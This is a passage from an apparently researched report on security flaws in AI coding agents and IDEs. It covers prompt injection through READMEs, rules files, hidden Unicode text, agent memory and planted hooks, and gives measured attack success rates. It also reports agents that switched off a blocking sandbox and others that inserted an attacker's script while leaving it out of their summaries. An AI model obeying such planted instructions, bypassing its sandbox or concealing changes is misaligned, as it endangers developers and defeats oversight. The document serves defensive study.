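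| Product | Rule that failed | What the attacker could do | State on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Pages cannot run commands | Run a program after one key press | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser sets the address bar | Show a false address above a fake sign-in form | Fixed in 1.1.29 on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | Local files cannot read other files | Read files anywhere on the disk | Fixed |
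| VS Code | Local files cannot read other files | Read files anywhere on the disk | Not fixed |
| OpenAI Codex | Local files cannot read other files | Read files anywhere on the disk | Not fixed |

#### How a local page reads the rest of the disk

Forever built a project that looked like a financial report. When a developer asks the assistant to set it up by following the README, the assistant offers a link to an HTML file in the project. If she clicks the link, a script in the file searches the disk with no visible sign. On Forever's test machine, the script collected login keys, access tokens and files of project secrets, and sent them out.

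VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to confine local pages to the project folder, but their check did not cover web workers, which are background scripts that a page can start. Codex had no folder check. On a Mac, the script located files by reading the hidden index files that the operating system leaves in folders the user has opened.

The model plays only a small part in this attack. The developer asked it to follow the README, so it might offer the link even if it resisted every hidden instruction. It doesn't request any of the file reads. The developer opens the page herself and the browser runs the script, so no approval prompt appears.

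A second team, Noma Labs, found much the same weakness in Claude Desktop. Its attack, SneakPeek, hid the script in a test coverage report. According to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, the developer only had to ask Claude to review or edit the report for the app to display it in a preview pane.

Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* explains why the pane ran the script. The pane loaded small HTML files under a policy that blocked scripts, but it saved files larger than 256 KB to disk and opened them as local files. For those files, the policy did not block scripts and the filter against reading local files was inactive. Anthropic first blocked the direct way of reading files, but Noma got around that with a web worker. A fuller fix followed in August 2026.

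Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever's reports on the grounds that the user had trusted the folder. Anthropic later accepted a report that Noma had filed one day after Forever's. Forever reported the Codex flaw to OpenAI on 27 July and had heard nothing back by 29 October.

#### How the Cursor and Copilot flaws worked

In Cursor, the attacker's web page showed a button labelled "Start setup", with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer approved with one press of Enter. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack does not work every time because it depends on how the model responds.

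Copilot let a page report its own address and checked only that the text looked like a web address. Forever's page could therefore display GitHub's login address above a fake sign-in form. The agent's list of open tabs repeated the false address, so the agent had no better information than the developer. The flaw could trick a developer into giving away a password, but it did not let the page run commands or read files. Help Net Security therefore overstates the Copilot flaw when it writes that a page or file "reached the computer behind the browser" in all five products.

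Cornelißen notes that Forever sells monitoring software for AI agents, which makes its report partly an advertisement, but considers the technical details well documented. Other evidence supports several of the findings. Cursor and GitHub changed their products, and Noma reported a similar flaw in Claude Desktop. The VS Code and Codex findings have less independent support, though Microsoft's stated reason for declining the report was that the user trusts the folder, not that the attack fails.

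### What "Secure for AI" asks of designers

Marzouk draws a principle from his findings and calls it "Secure for AI". Software companies already aim to make products secure by design, with protections planned from the start, and secure by default, so users are safe without changing settings. He wants designers to also consider how someone could abuse a product's AI components over time.

Under Marzouk's principle, a vendor that adds an agent to an editor must review every older feature that acts on the contents of files. Automatic schema downloads, for example, were a reasonable default until an agent could write a JSON file after reading a stranger's text.

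Marzouk applies the principle outside editors too. The security company Aikido found that planted text could trick agents running in GitHub Actions, a service that automates work on a repository, into misusing high-privilege tools. He told The Hacker News that this was another case of an existing application becoming riskier once someone connected an agent to it.

Rehberger's view suggests that the "Secure for AI" principle may not be needed. He writes that design flaws of this kind "should be easily caught during threat modeling", which means working out who could attack a product and how. The Copilot flaw gives him some support, since he, Vervier and Marzouk all reported it and GitHub's own tester found a similar one. But many vendors released products with such flaws, so they either skipped threat modeling or did it without considering the base IDE. The principle is most useful as a reminder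 to repeat threat modeling when adding an agent, since it doesn't tell a designer which features to restrict.

EMBRACE fits the principle less well. The vendors had weakened existing browser protections specifically for AI. A designer would not need a new principle to see the danger in letting a local page read the whole disk. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about browsers with built-in agents. It traces their flaws to poor isolation and compares the attacks to types that web developers have spent years learning to prevent.

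### Is IDEsaster a new class of vulnerability?

Marzouk presents IDEsaster as a new class of vulnerability, separate from attacks that rely on an agent's tools or settings alone.

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have used the term "confused deputy" for a program that has more authority than the person directing it and misuses that authority on their behalf. The program-path attack involves two confused deputies. The first is the agent, which has permission to edit the project's settings and does so after a stranger's text misleads the model. The second is the editor, which can start programs and runs the attacker's because it treats the settings as the developer's wishes.

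Attackers can also exploit editor settings without an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* reports a flaw in Code Runner, a VS Code extension with more than 37 million downloads. An attacker who persuades a developer to change her settings file can run code on her machine. Marzouk's program-path attack also relies on an edited settings file, but there the agent makes the edit.

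Browsers have a comparable problem. *User Profiles* (2025) found that any program able to write to a user's home folder could install code in a browser, redirect its traffic or change its permissions just by editing configuration files.

VS Code's developers already knew that project settings could be dangerous, because its restricted mode for untrusted folders stops tasks from starting automatically and limits certain settings. This weakens Marzouk's claim that vendors treated the older features as inherently safe. The mode protected users from settings that came with a stranger's project, but not from settings that an agent wrote after the user had trusted the folder.

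Existing categories can also describe these flaws. Microsoft filed CVE-2025-53773 under command injection and CVE-2025-64660 under improper access control, two categories that predate coding agents. But improper access control is too broad to help an engineer find similar flaws. The category for CVE-2025-62453, improper validation of AI output, is closer to the problem but doesn't cover the editor's role.

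Attackers now need less access. The attacks in *User Profiles* start with a program that can already write to the user's files, and the Code Runner attack starts with a developer who agrees to change her settings. An IDEsaster attack can start with a bug report, because the attacker can use the agent to write files.

Marzouk has therefore found a new way to produce an old kind of mistake. Calling these flaws a "new class" is fair if it means that testers should look for them together, but misleading if it suggests that nobody knew how to prevent such mistakes. The traditional remedy for a confused deputy is to check whose authority is behind each request. The editor cannot do this when it reads a settings file, because the file does not record who wrote each value, so the agent program has to make the check earlier, when it receives the model's edit request.

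## What can a project's configuration run before the model reads anything?

Some project settings start a program as soon as a developer opens the folder or begins a session. If such a setting was already in the project when she cloned it, neither checking the model's edit requests nor using a model that resists every injection would protect her from it.

### Settings that act as startup code

Claude Code reads a settings file from inside the repository, so everyone who clones a project gets the same configuration. Anyone who can commit to the repository can change that file. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), from the security company Check Point, examines what a malicious contributor could do with this settings file and with the file that defines a project's MCP servers. The table also includes folder-open tasks, which are a feature of the editor.

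| Configuration | Ordinary use | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Formatting code after each edit, or blocking changes to production files | At a set event, such as the start of a session |
| Folder-open task | Preparing a project for work | When the editor opens the folder |
| Project-defined MCP server | Giving everyone on a team the same tools | When a session begins |
| Address of the model service | Sending requests through a company's own server | With the agent program's first request |

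The first three start a program on the developer's machine. A changed address instead makes the agent program send its requests, including the developer's credentials, to whatever server the setting specifies.

Teams use hooks because a model may fail to follow an instruction to format the code, whereas a hook runs every time. Visual Studio Code's release notes, *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), describe hooks as running code "deterministically with guaranteed outcomes". An attacker benefits from the same reliability if the agent program accepts hooks from the project.

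### Check Point's findings in Claude Code

Donenfeld and Vanunu reported three flaws to Anthropic between July and October 2025. They published their account on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three.

| What the project file did | When it took effect | Reported | Fixed | Public entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a hook | After the developer accepted the trust dialog | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025, version 1.0.87 | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, 29 August 2025 |
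| Started an MCP server | Before she could answer | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025, version 1.0.111 | CVE-2025-59536, 3 October 2025 |
| Redirected the agent's traffic | Before she could answer | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025, version 2.0.65 | CVE-2026-21852, 21 January 2026 |

The version numbers come from The Hacker News (2026), which dates the fixes slightly later than Check Point does. For example, the fix for CVE-2025-59536 dates from September, but Anthropic published the entry in October.

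#### Hooks

The researchers wrote a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. When they started Claude Code in the project, they saw a dialog for confirming that they trusted the files, with a notice that Claude Code might execute them "with your permission". They expected a second prompt before the hook ran, since Claude Code required approval for ordinary commands. But the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the dialog.

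GitLab's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), attributes the flaw to a warning that did not make clear what developers were allowing by accepting it. Anthropic rewrote the warning, but hooks still run once the developer accepts it.

Readers can easily confuse the hooks flaw with CVE-2025-59536, because Check Point describes both in one article whose title gives only the CVE numbers. The hooks flaw has its own advisory. *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), the official entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes code that ran before the user accepted the dialog, which matches the MCP flaw.

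#### Project-defined servers

By the time Donenfeld and Vanunu tested MCP servers, the new dialog warned that commands in the project's server file might run. So they looked for a way to start a server without the developer's consent, and found two settings that approve MCP servers in advance. One approves every server the project defines, and the other approves servers by name. Both could be set in the repository's own settings file.

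The attacker could therefore define a server in one project file and approve it in another. When the researchers started Claude Code, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it. Anthropic's fix prevents project servers from starting before the user approves, regardless of the repository's settings. Servers still start once the user accepts the dialog, as in Adversa AI's *TrustFall*.

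#### Redirected traffic

The researchers found the third flaw by accident. To study Claude Code's traffic, they changed the setting that holds the address of Anthropic's service so that requests went through their own proxy. The proxy began receiving requests before the researchers had answered the trust dialog. Some requests contained file names and recent commit messages from the repository, and every request included the researchers' full API key, which Anthropic uses to identify and bill a customer.

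An attacker could put the same setting in a repository, with the address of their own server. Starting Claude Code in the folder would then send the developer's key to that server, even if she went on to decline to trust the folder. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* describes the same sequence. Anthropic now delays all requests until the user has accepted the trust dialog. Nothing in Check Point's account suggests that this stops a trusted project's settings from redirecting those requests.

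GitHub scored this flaw 5.3 out of 10 and the MCP flaw 8.7. The lower score seems reasonable because this flaw runs no code on the developer's machine, but it may understate the damage to a team. Anthropic's service lets several keys share a store of uploaded files. Donenfeld and Vanunu could not download a file another user had uploaded, so they asked Claude to copy it with its code execution tool. The service treated the copy as Claude's own output and let them download it. A thief with one key could therefore read all the files a team keeps there.

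#### Configuration that belongs to another tool

A related flaw involved the configuration file of Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages, rather than Claude Code's own settings. Yarn's file can name plugins to load or a different copy of Yarn to run. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Claude Code checked Yarn's version number before the developer had accepted the trust dialog. That check alone could make Yarn run code from the project.

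An agent program therefore has to delay its own hooks and servers and also avoid starting any other program that reads configuration from the folder. The vendor may not know which programs do.

### Tasks that start when a folder opens

A VS Code project can define tasks, such as compiling its code, and set a task to run whenever the editor opens the folder, provided the developer has trusted that folder. The feature works without AI. Attackers were already using it by January 2026, when Mertens (2026) drew attention to it in *Automatic Script Execution In Visual Studio Code*, written for the SANS Internet Storm Center.

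Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* summarises a Jamf Threat Labs report on real attacks. The attackers often presented a repository as part of a recruitment process or a technical assignment. When the victim opened and trusted the repository, VS Code processed its task file. On a Mac, the task downloaded a JavaScript program and ran it in the background, where it could keep running after the victim closed the editor.

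Cursor inherited the task feature but shipped with workspace trust turned off. Oasis Security showed that a folder-open task could run as soon as a developer opened a project, without a confirmation prompt. Particle News reports that Cursor's developer, Anysphere, decided to keep this behaviour and planned to update its guidance on enabling workspace trust.

VS Code 1.109, released on 4 February 2026, changed the default so that automatic tasks stay off unless users enable them in their own settings. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team had announced the change during an online discussion of Jamf's report. He also warned that a developer who trusts a malicious folder would still be vulnerable, because extensions and other features can run code from it too.

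Imms is right about the limits of the change, but it still closes a route that attackers were using and that took only one file to exploit. Version 1.109 also opened a similar route. VS Code began to read Claude Code's configuration files directly, and an update to the same version added hooks in preview, including hooks that run when a session starts. According to Visual Studio Code's release notes, the editor looks for hooks in Claude Code's settings files in the project and in the user's home folder. Teams therefore don't have to maintain two sets of files, but one planted hook may work in both products.

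### How one injected edit becomes startup code

An attacker who can't write to the settings folder may be able to get the agent to do it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Attack*, describe an attack of this kind. They are a different team from the one behind *Your AI, My Shell*. Their attack has two stages:

1. **Infection.** The agent reads instructions from an outside source. While making a configuration change that the developer asked for, it also writes the attacker's command into the file.
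2. **Persistence.** The command stays in the file, and the editor or a build tool runs it whenever the developer uses the feature that the file configures.

Only the infection stage depends on misleading the model. After that, the attack can continue without the attacker doing anything, even if the original instructions are gone. If antivirus software deletes the malware, the command in the configuration file can download it again.

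In the researchers' demonstration, the developer asks her agent to install an MCP server from an attacker's altered copy of a repository. The agent follows the README and records the server's start command, which the attacker has changed to run their own program before the real server. Because the server responds normally, the agent program reports no error and the installation looks successful to the developer.

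When the README included a download from an address unrelated to the server, the agent often left it out without comment, but it included the download when the researchers used an address that appeared to belong to the server's makers.

Liu and colleagues tested nine combinations of agent and editor, with models that were current in 2025. The attacker's command ran in eight:

- Cline and GitHub Copilot in VS Code
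- Copilot and Augment in JetBrains editors
- Trae, Windsurf, Lingma and Zed

The attack failed only in Cursor. The researchers suspect that Cursor filtered out chained commands in the server file, and they expect attacks through its other configuration files to work. In the eight successful cases, the developer had to approve between one and five actions when auto-approval was off. With auto-approval on, six of the eight needed no approval and Lingma needed one. Copilot in JetBrains had no auto-approval option. The results show whether the attack worked in each product, but not how often.

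One weakness of the demonstration is that installing an MCP server from an attacker's repository already lets the attacker run code, because the attacker could have altered the server itself. Using the configuration file mainly makes the malicious command harder to find, since it stays in the developer's settings even if she inspects the server's code or replaces it with a clean copy. The attack matters more if the instructions come from a blog post about a genuine server, because the attacker then controls none of the code she installs.

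In the researchers' survey, 80% of respondents had already let an agent set up an environment from a README or were very willing to. The sample was small, and the paper gives its size as 124 in one place and 112 in another.

Some of the files belong to the repository, so a developer who commits her changes may pass the attacker's command on to her colleagues. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that reviewers tend to treat such files as metadata and rarely examine them as closely as code. Liu and colleagues warned that an infection could spread through a project like a worm (malware that copies itself), and a real worm spread this way in May 2026.

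### Mini Shai-Hulud

Mini Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the public registry where most JavaScript developers get packages. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* traces one wave to the compromised account of a maintainer of the @antv packages. The attackers used the account to publish infected versions.

Once the malware was running on a developer's machine, it used her GitHub access to spread. According to OpenSourceMalware, it went through every repository her account could reach and wrote a folder-open task into up to fifty branches, or parallel versions, of each one. It also added a script and a Claude Code settings file with a session-start hook to run it. A developer who never opened the project in VS Code could therefore still run the malware by starting Claude Code there.

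According to Sonar, the hook downloaded a program for running JavaScript, then used it to search more than 80 environment variables and 130 file paths for credentials. The malware sent what it found to a server disguised as an ordinary monitoring service. Nothing appeared in the terminal, and the search ran again at the start of each session.

The persistence stage was the same as the one *Cuckoo Attack* describes, but the infection needed no model because the malware edited the files itself. It also had an advantage over an attack from a stranger's repository, because it wrote to projects that the developer and her colleagues already worked on and had probably trusted long before.

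Attackers had used tasks before. OpenSourceMalware reports that an earlier campaign, known as PolinRider or TasksJacker, had been active in more than 1,900 public repositories. Mini Shai-Hulud automated the method and added the agent hook. Sonar calls it the first supply-chain attack in the wild designed to persist through a coding agent's sessions.

The number of affected packages is less certain. Hive Security, a small security blog, counts 323 compromised npm packages on 19 May 2026, in the @antv family and related ones. This figure does not come from npm or the maintainers, and it covers only one wave of a larger set of campaigns.

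VS Code changed its default for automatic tasks more than three months before the May attack, so the change was not a response to the attack. In version 1.109 or later, the planted task should not start by itself unless the user has turned automatic tasks back on. The new default does not affect the Claude Code hook.

### Why removing the package is not enough

After an attack through npm, developers normally replace the infected package with a clean version. Hive Security warns that this leaves the backdoor in place, because the hooks and tasks are in the project's configuration rather than in the folder that holds installed packages.

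The accounts also differ on what to look for. OpenSourceMalware and Sonar give different names for the script behind the Claude Code hook, possibly because they examined different waves. Backslash Security describes a version in which the VS Code task runs a script from Claude Code's folder and the Claude Code hook runs one from VS Code's folder. Searching for a single file name or in a single tool's folder could therefore miss part of the infection, so checking every hook and task that can start automatically is safer.

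Cleaning the main branch is also not enough if the malware has written to fifty others, because a colleague who switches to an old branch would bring the files back. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* adds the Claude Code settings file in the user's home folder to the list of places to check. A hook there applies to all of that user's projects, so deleting the infected repository would not remove it.

Expel advises developers to disable any background services the malware installed before they replace stolen passwords and keys, because a service that is still running could steal the new ones. The developer should also inspect the files with a plain text viewer rather than open the project and ask her agent to look for malware. If the hook is still there, it runs when the session starts, before the agent receives her request.

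In June 2026, attackers using some of the same infrastructure added startup files for several coding tools to Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository. They added session-start hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and a task for VS Code. For Cursor, they added a rules file, which works only if the model follows it.

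## How does a poisoned rules file change what the agent does?

A poisoned rules file works only if the model follows it, but the agent program presents the file's text to the model as the project's own instructions, which makes the model more likely to do so.

### How rules files reach the model

The table compares four agents. It is based on Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Cursor's *Rules* and GitHub's guide to custom instructions.

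| Agent | Project files | When they load | If instructions conflict | How the developer can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md and a folder of further rules | At launch, from the working folder and those above it; in subfolders, when the agent reads a file there | The model receives both and may pick one arbitrarily | A command lists the loaded files |
| Codex | AGENTS.md, or an override file beside it | Once per run, from the project's top folder down to the working folder | The file nearest the working folder takes precedence | A log records them |
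| Cursor | A folder of rules, or AGENTS.md | In every chat, or only for certain files or tasks, depending on the rule | Team rules come first, then project rules, then the user's own | A settings page lists all rules |
| GitHub Copilot | Copilot's own instructions files, or AGENTS.md | With each request, or only for matching files | The nearest AGENTS.md takes precedence over others | A reply's list of references includes the file |

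In both Cursor and Claude Code, a project's rules take priority over the developer's personal ones. If a developer has told her agent never to add outside scripts, a rules file in a repository she cloned from a stranger can therefore override that instruction. An organisation can set rules that its developers cannot switch off, but Cursor warns against relying on them as the only security control.

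Codex reads at most one rules file per folder, and it chooses an override file over AGENTS.md when both are present. An attacker could therefore add an override file and leave the project's AGENTS.md untouched. One planted file can also reach several agents. Cursor reads CLAUDE.md the same way it reads AGENTS.md, and GitHub lists AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md among the files that Copilot's cloud agent supports.

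The developer can find out which files the agent loaded, but she has to look. Copilot's chat view doesn't show custom instructions, so she has to expand the list of references under a reply and open the file from there. In Claude Code, she has to type a command.

An attacker can give an instruction more authority by moving it from a README to a rules file. A README usually reaches the model as tool output, after a request to read it, and models learn to give tool output the lowest priority. Claude Code instead sends its rules file, CLAUDE.md, as a user message right after the system prompt. Cursor puts its rules at the start of the context and describes them as "system-level instructions".

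A malicious instruction lasts longer in a rules file than in a README. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation to free up space, it may lose details from a README. It then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back into the conversation.

A project can also turn its README into a rules file. Claude Code lets CLAUDE.md import other files, and an example in Anthropic's documentation imports the README. Anyone who can edit that README can then give the agent standing instructions. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project imports files from outside the project, but the README is inside it, so this check doesn't apply.

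### The Rules File Backdoor

Developers often copy rules files from other people. Community sites collect rules for Cursor, and AWS publishes a recommended file to copy into CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit this habit. Karliner's company, Pillar Security, calls the attack the Rules File Backdoor.

Pillar's researchers wrote a rules file that appeared harmless. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the visible text was an instruction to follow best practices for HTML5, the language of web pages. The researchers used invisible characters to hide a second instruction, which was to add an external script to the end of every file. To keep the model from refusing, they wrote in the hidden text that the script was necessary for security and part of company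 policy. The hidden text also included an instruction not to mention the script to the developer.

The researchers then asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page, and it produced one that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled. Copilot added the script too, and neither assistant mentioned it. A script like this runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page, and the attacker can later change what it does without touching the project again.

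The model generates its reply to the developer from the same context as the code, so an instruction that changes the code can also change the description of the work in the reply. Karliner writes that the attack leaves no trace in the chat history or coding logs. The script was in the finished page in ordinary characters, though, so a developer could have spotted it by reading the page, but not from the assistant's summary.

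Karliner doesn't say how many attempts the researchers made or which models they used. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack could work in March 2025, but not how often.

### How text can be invisible to people but not to a model

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, includes some characters with no visible shape. A zero-width joiner affects how neighbouring characters combine, and a bidirectional marker controls the direction of text in languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. Unicode's Tags block contains invisible counterparts of the English letters, digits and punctuation marks. An editor may show nothing where these characters occur, but the agent program sends them to the model with the rest of the file, and the model may be able to read them.

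For example, one entry in Karliner's own list of references contains an invisible request to AI systems that read the page for emoji and a joke about getting hacked. A human reader sees only the title of a tool for hiding text.

Hidden characters can also get past human reviewers. Pillar found that they stayed invisible in GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, so a maintainer could read all the visible text of a new rule and accept it without noticing that it was poisoned.

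### The vendors' responses

Karliner reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it kept to this position after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March, the day it received the report, that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

These replies are reasonable for the generated page, where the developer could see the script, but less convincing for the rules file, because she couldn't properly review text that didn't appear on her screen.

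GitHub addressed part of this problem on 1 May 2025, when it added a warning to its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. It advises users to open such a file in an editor that shows the hidden characters, as VS Code does by default, and to check whether those characters are necessary.

GitHub's warning about hidden characters appears only when someone views the file on its website. It can't help a developer who clones a repository without looking at its files there, pastes a rule from a forum, or installs a package that writes a rules file. It doesn't remove the characters or stop an agent from loading them. Some hidden characters have legitimate uses, so a person still has to decide whether the warning matters.

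A malicious rule in ordinary letters triggers no warning. For example, an attacker could add a rule recommending an outdated encryption method or requiring the agent to record every setting when a program fails. A reviewer might mistake either for a poor convention written in good faith.

Attackers can also hide instructions in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't show when it renders a Markdown file. Claude Code removes most of these comments from CLAUDE.md before the text reaches the model. Anthropic presents this as a way to save space, but it also helps block instructions hidden this way. The model still receives the comments if it opens the file with its ordinary reading tool.

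### Harmful commands and insecure code

A poisoned rule can cause immediate damage by leading the agent to run a harmful command. Backslash Security demonstrated an attack through AGENTS.md on the command-line version of Codex, in a mode designed to run without a user. The instruction used in the attack no longer works. Backslash argues that the underlying weakness remains because Codex's safety checks depend on the mode, and it advises developers never to use the unattended mode on a repository they didn't write.

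An immediate attack requires the agent to make a suspicious tool call, which an approval prompt or a sandbox might stop. The Rules File Backdoor doesn't need a suspicious call. The developer asks for a web page and the agent writes one, so an approval prompt for the edit would look normal. The damage begins when someone uses the page, possibly months later and on a computer that the developer's sandbox doesn't protect.

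Karliner lists other changes that a rule could introduce:

- weak encryption
- login checks that an attacker can bypass
- missing checks on what users type
- debugging code that leaks passwords and keys

Pillar demonstrated only the external script. The changes on this list could be harder to catch than that script because developers make the same mistakes on their own, so a reviewer who finds one has little reason to suspect the rules file.

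An automated reviewer may be no more reliable, because it can read the same rules file. According to GitHub, Copilot's code review follows a repository's custom instructions by default. An attacker could therefore use one poisoned file to instruct the coding agent to add a script and the reviewer to ignore it. The repository's owner can stop the reviewer from using these instructions, but would have to know about the risk.

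### How a poisoned rule spreads and persists

A poisoned rule stays in force until someone removes it, unlike a harmful command that runs once. Once the rule is in a repository, it can affect every teammate's agent in every new session. Karliner notes that poisoned rules often survive when someone forks a project (makes a separate copy of it). They can also spread through the templates that developers use to start new projects. Removing the rule from the original repository does not remove it from the copies.

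Some convenience features could spread a poisoned rule further. Cursor can import rules from a GitHub repository and sync them into a project. If it continues to sync them, an attacker who takes over that repository could change the rules in every project that uses them. Claude Code's command for generating a project's CLAUDE.md reads any existing AGENTS.md and the rules files of several other tools, and includes the parts it selects as relevant. A poisoned rule could end up in the new file and remain there after someone deleted the old one.

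Attackers have already exploited skills, a related format, on a large scale. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in a major marketplace. Another campaign ran throughout July 2026, reached more than 1.7 million installations and stole login keys and access tokens.

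Li and colleagues attribute the most severe threats partly to two features of skills that rules files largely share. A skill's main file consists entirely of instructions, so separating instructions from data would not help, and a single approval lasts indefinitely. Skills differ from rules files, however, in that they can include their own executable scripts. The figures show how quickly shared instructions can spread, but they do not measure how many rules files are poisoned.

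### How an agent can write its own standing instructions

An attacker who can't edit a rules file might still change it through the agent, because agents can write rules too. Cursor's agent can create a rules file from a description in the chat. Cursor also suggests mentioning the agent in a bug report or pull request to have it update a rule. Both features are meant for the developer, but planted text could try to make the agent create or update rules with its file-editing tool.

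Claude Code also keeps notes without being asked. Its auto memory feature, which is on by default, stores build commands, lessons from debugging and the developer's preferences. The model decides what is worth saving. At the start of every conversation, the agent program loads the first 200 lines of the main notes file, or the first 25 KB if that is less.

Other vendors also encourage their models to use memory. Paixão and colleagues found that guidance on memory made up 11% to 13% of the instruction text, excluding tool definitions, in the latest releases of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code.

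Suppose the developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in her own company's project, and an attacker wrote the bug report. One exposure could then become permanent:

1. The agent reads the report, which includes a false statement about how the project handles passwords.
2. The model treats the statement as a project convention, and the agent saves it as a note.
3. The developer closes the bug, and a colleague may even delete the report.
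4. The agent program loads the note in the next session, before she types anything.

The model first receives the statement in a stranger's bug report, but in the next session it receives the statement as something the agent learned about the project. Unless the model recorded the source, nothing in the note links the statement to the attacker.

This sequence is an inference from documented features, and it works only if the model accepts the false statement and saves it. The Codex attack reported in October 2026 is related evidence that an agent can make an attack permanent, since it led the agent to change settings for every later session.

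The best file to poison depends on whom the attacker wants to affect and who might notice. A change to a project's CLAUDE.md can reach the whole team, but it shows up in the project's history, where a colleague might question it. The notes Claude Code saves to memory stay on one machine, outside the repository, so they don't appear in a pull request. Claude Code shows a message when it writes to memory, and the developer can open and edit the notes, but she would have to recognise a false one.

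### Memory and rules files written by malicious packages

Researchers at Cisco demonstrated an attack called MemoryTrap that poisons Claude Code's memory. It affected every project and session, even after the computer restarted, and led Claude to give insecure advice. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) reports that a single poisoned memory could also spread to other users and to subagents, which are helper sessions that handle part of a task.

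According to a summary on daily.dev, the researchers wrote this memory using a script that npm runs automatically after it installs a package, so the agent didn't write it itself. Their result is evidence of what a poisoned memory can do once it exists, but it doesn't show that planted text can cause an agent to create one.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher calls this the right fix and says it reduced that particular way for memory to override other instructions. Claude Code still loads auto memory at the start of each conversation, so a poisoned note can still reach the model, though perhaps with less authority.

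A malicious package can plant a poisoned rules file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (dated 20 April 2026 in Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, 2026) describes a compromised Go library that wrote a malicious AGENTS.md if it detected that it was running in Codex's environment. The file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and to leave the change out of its summary of the pull request. Comments in the code contained similar instructions for the agent that wrote the summary.

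According to daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of an ordinary compromised dependency. That is fair for the start of the attack, because the library could already run code when it wrote the file. But the agent then adds the attacker's change to the developer's own source code and writes a summary that doesn't mention it. As with Mini Shai-Hulud, replacing the package could leave the attacker's additions in the project.

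## How often do agents follow injected instructions?

Demonstrations such as the Rules File Backdoor and the *Takedown* attacks show that an attack can work, but not how often. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 repeated their attacks often enough to measure a success rate. The rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because the agents differ and partly because the studies used different injected text, put it in different places, and defined success differently.

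### How often poisoned rules files worked in 2025

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu and colleagues ran the first large test, using a program they call AIShellJack. Its 314 payloads, or planted instructions, cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Examples include searching for passwords, creating user accounts and copying private files. The researchers adapted the payloads from a library of commands for testing security software and removed words such as "adversary" so that each request read like an ordinary technical task.

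In each test, AIShellJack opened a real project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, with one payload in the rules file. It then asked the agent to refactor the project, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. The agent had three minutes and could run any command without approval. Each test ran once.

In Cursor's Auto mode, where Cursor picks the model, 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of five projects was open. Liu and colleagues compared models on only one of these projects. On that project, the attack success rate for Cursor was 83.4% in Auto mode and 69.1% with Claude Sonnet 4, while the rate for Copilot was 52.2% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The headline range of 41% to 84% runs from Copilot's lowest result to Cursor's highest. The 17-percentage-point gap between projects suggests that the workspace had some effect, although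 Liu and colleagues write in their 2026 article that the results did not depend on it.

#### What the matching method counts

Most payloads describe a task without giving the command for it, so two agents can carry out the same attack with different commands. AIShellJack therefore splits the expected command and the agent's commands into terms and looks for matches. It treats 26 pairs of similar terms as equal, such as the names of two programs that download files. It counts a partial match as a success.

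This rule could count normal work as an attack, because agents often search for files while refactoring and some payloads are also instructions to search. In the researchers' manual check, AIShellJack had classified 99.1% of the sample correctly, which suggests that such errors were rare. If the share of incomplete attacks in that sample (about a tenth) applied to every configuration, the rate of completed attacks would range from roughly 37% to 75%.

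#### How much the wording matters

Liu and colleagues also tested 20 payloads in Cursor's Auto mode, varying the text around them. Changing the developer's request made little difference. Between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded, even when the request didn't mention the rules file.

The attacks' success depended heavily on the wording of the planted text. The original version presented the task as a compulsory first step and gave a technical reason for it. Removing the reason left 17 of the 20 attacks working, but removing the compulsory heading and keeping the reason stopped them all. The high rates in the main test therefore apply to wording that worked well on these agents, and a less careful attacker could have failed almost every time.

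### Is a rules file more effective than other files?

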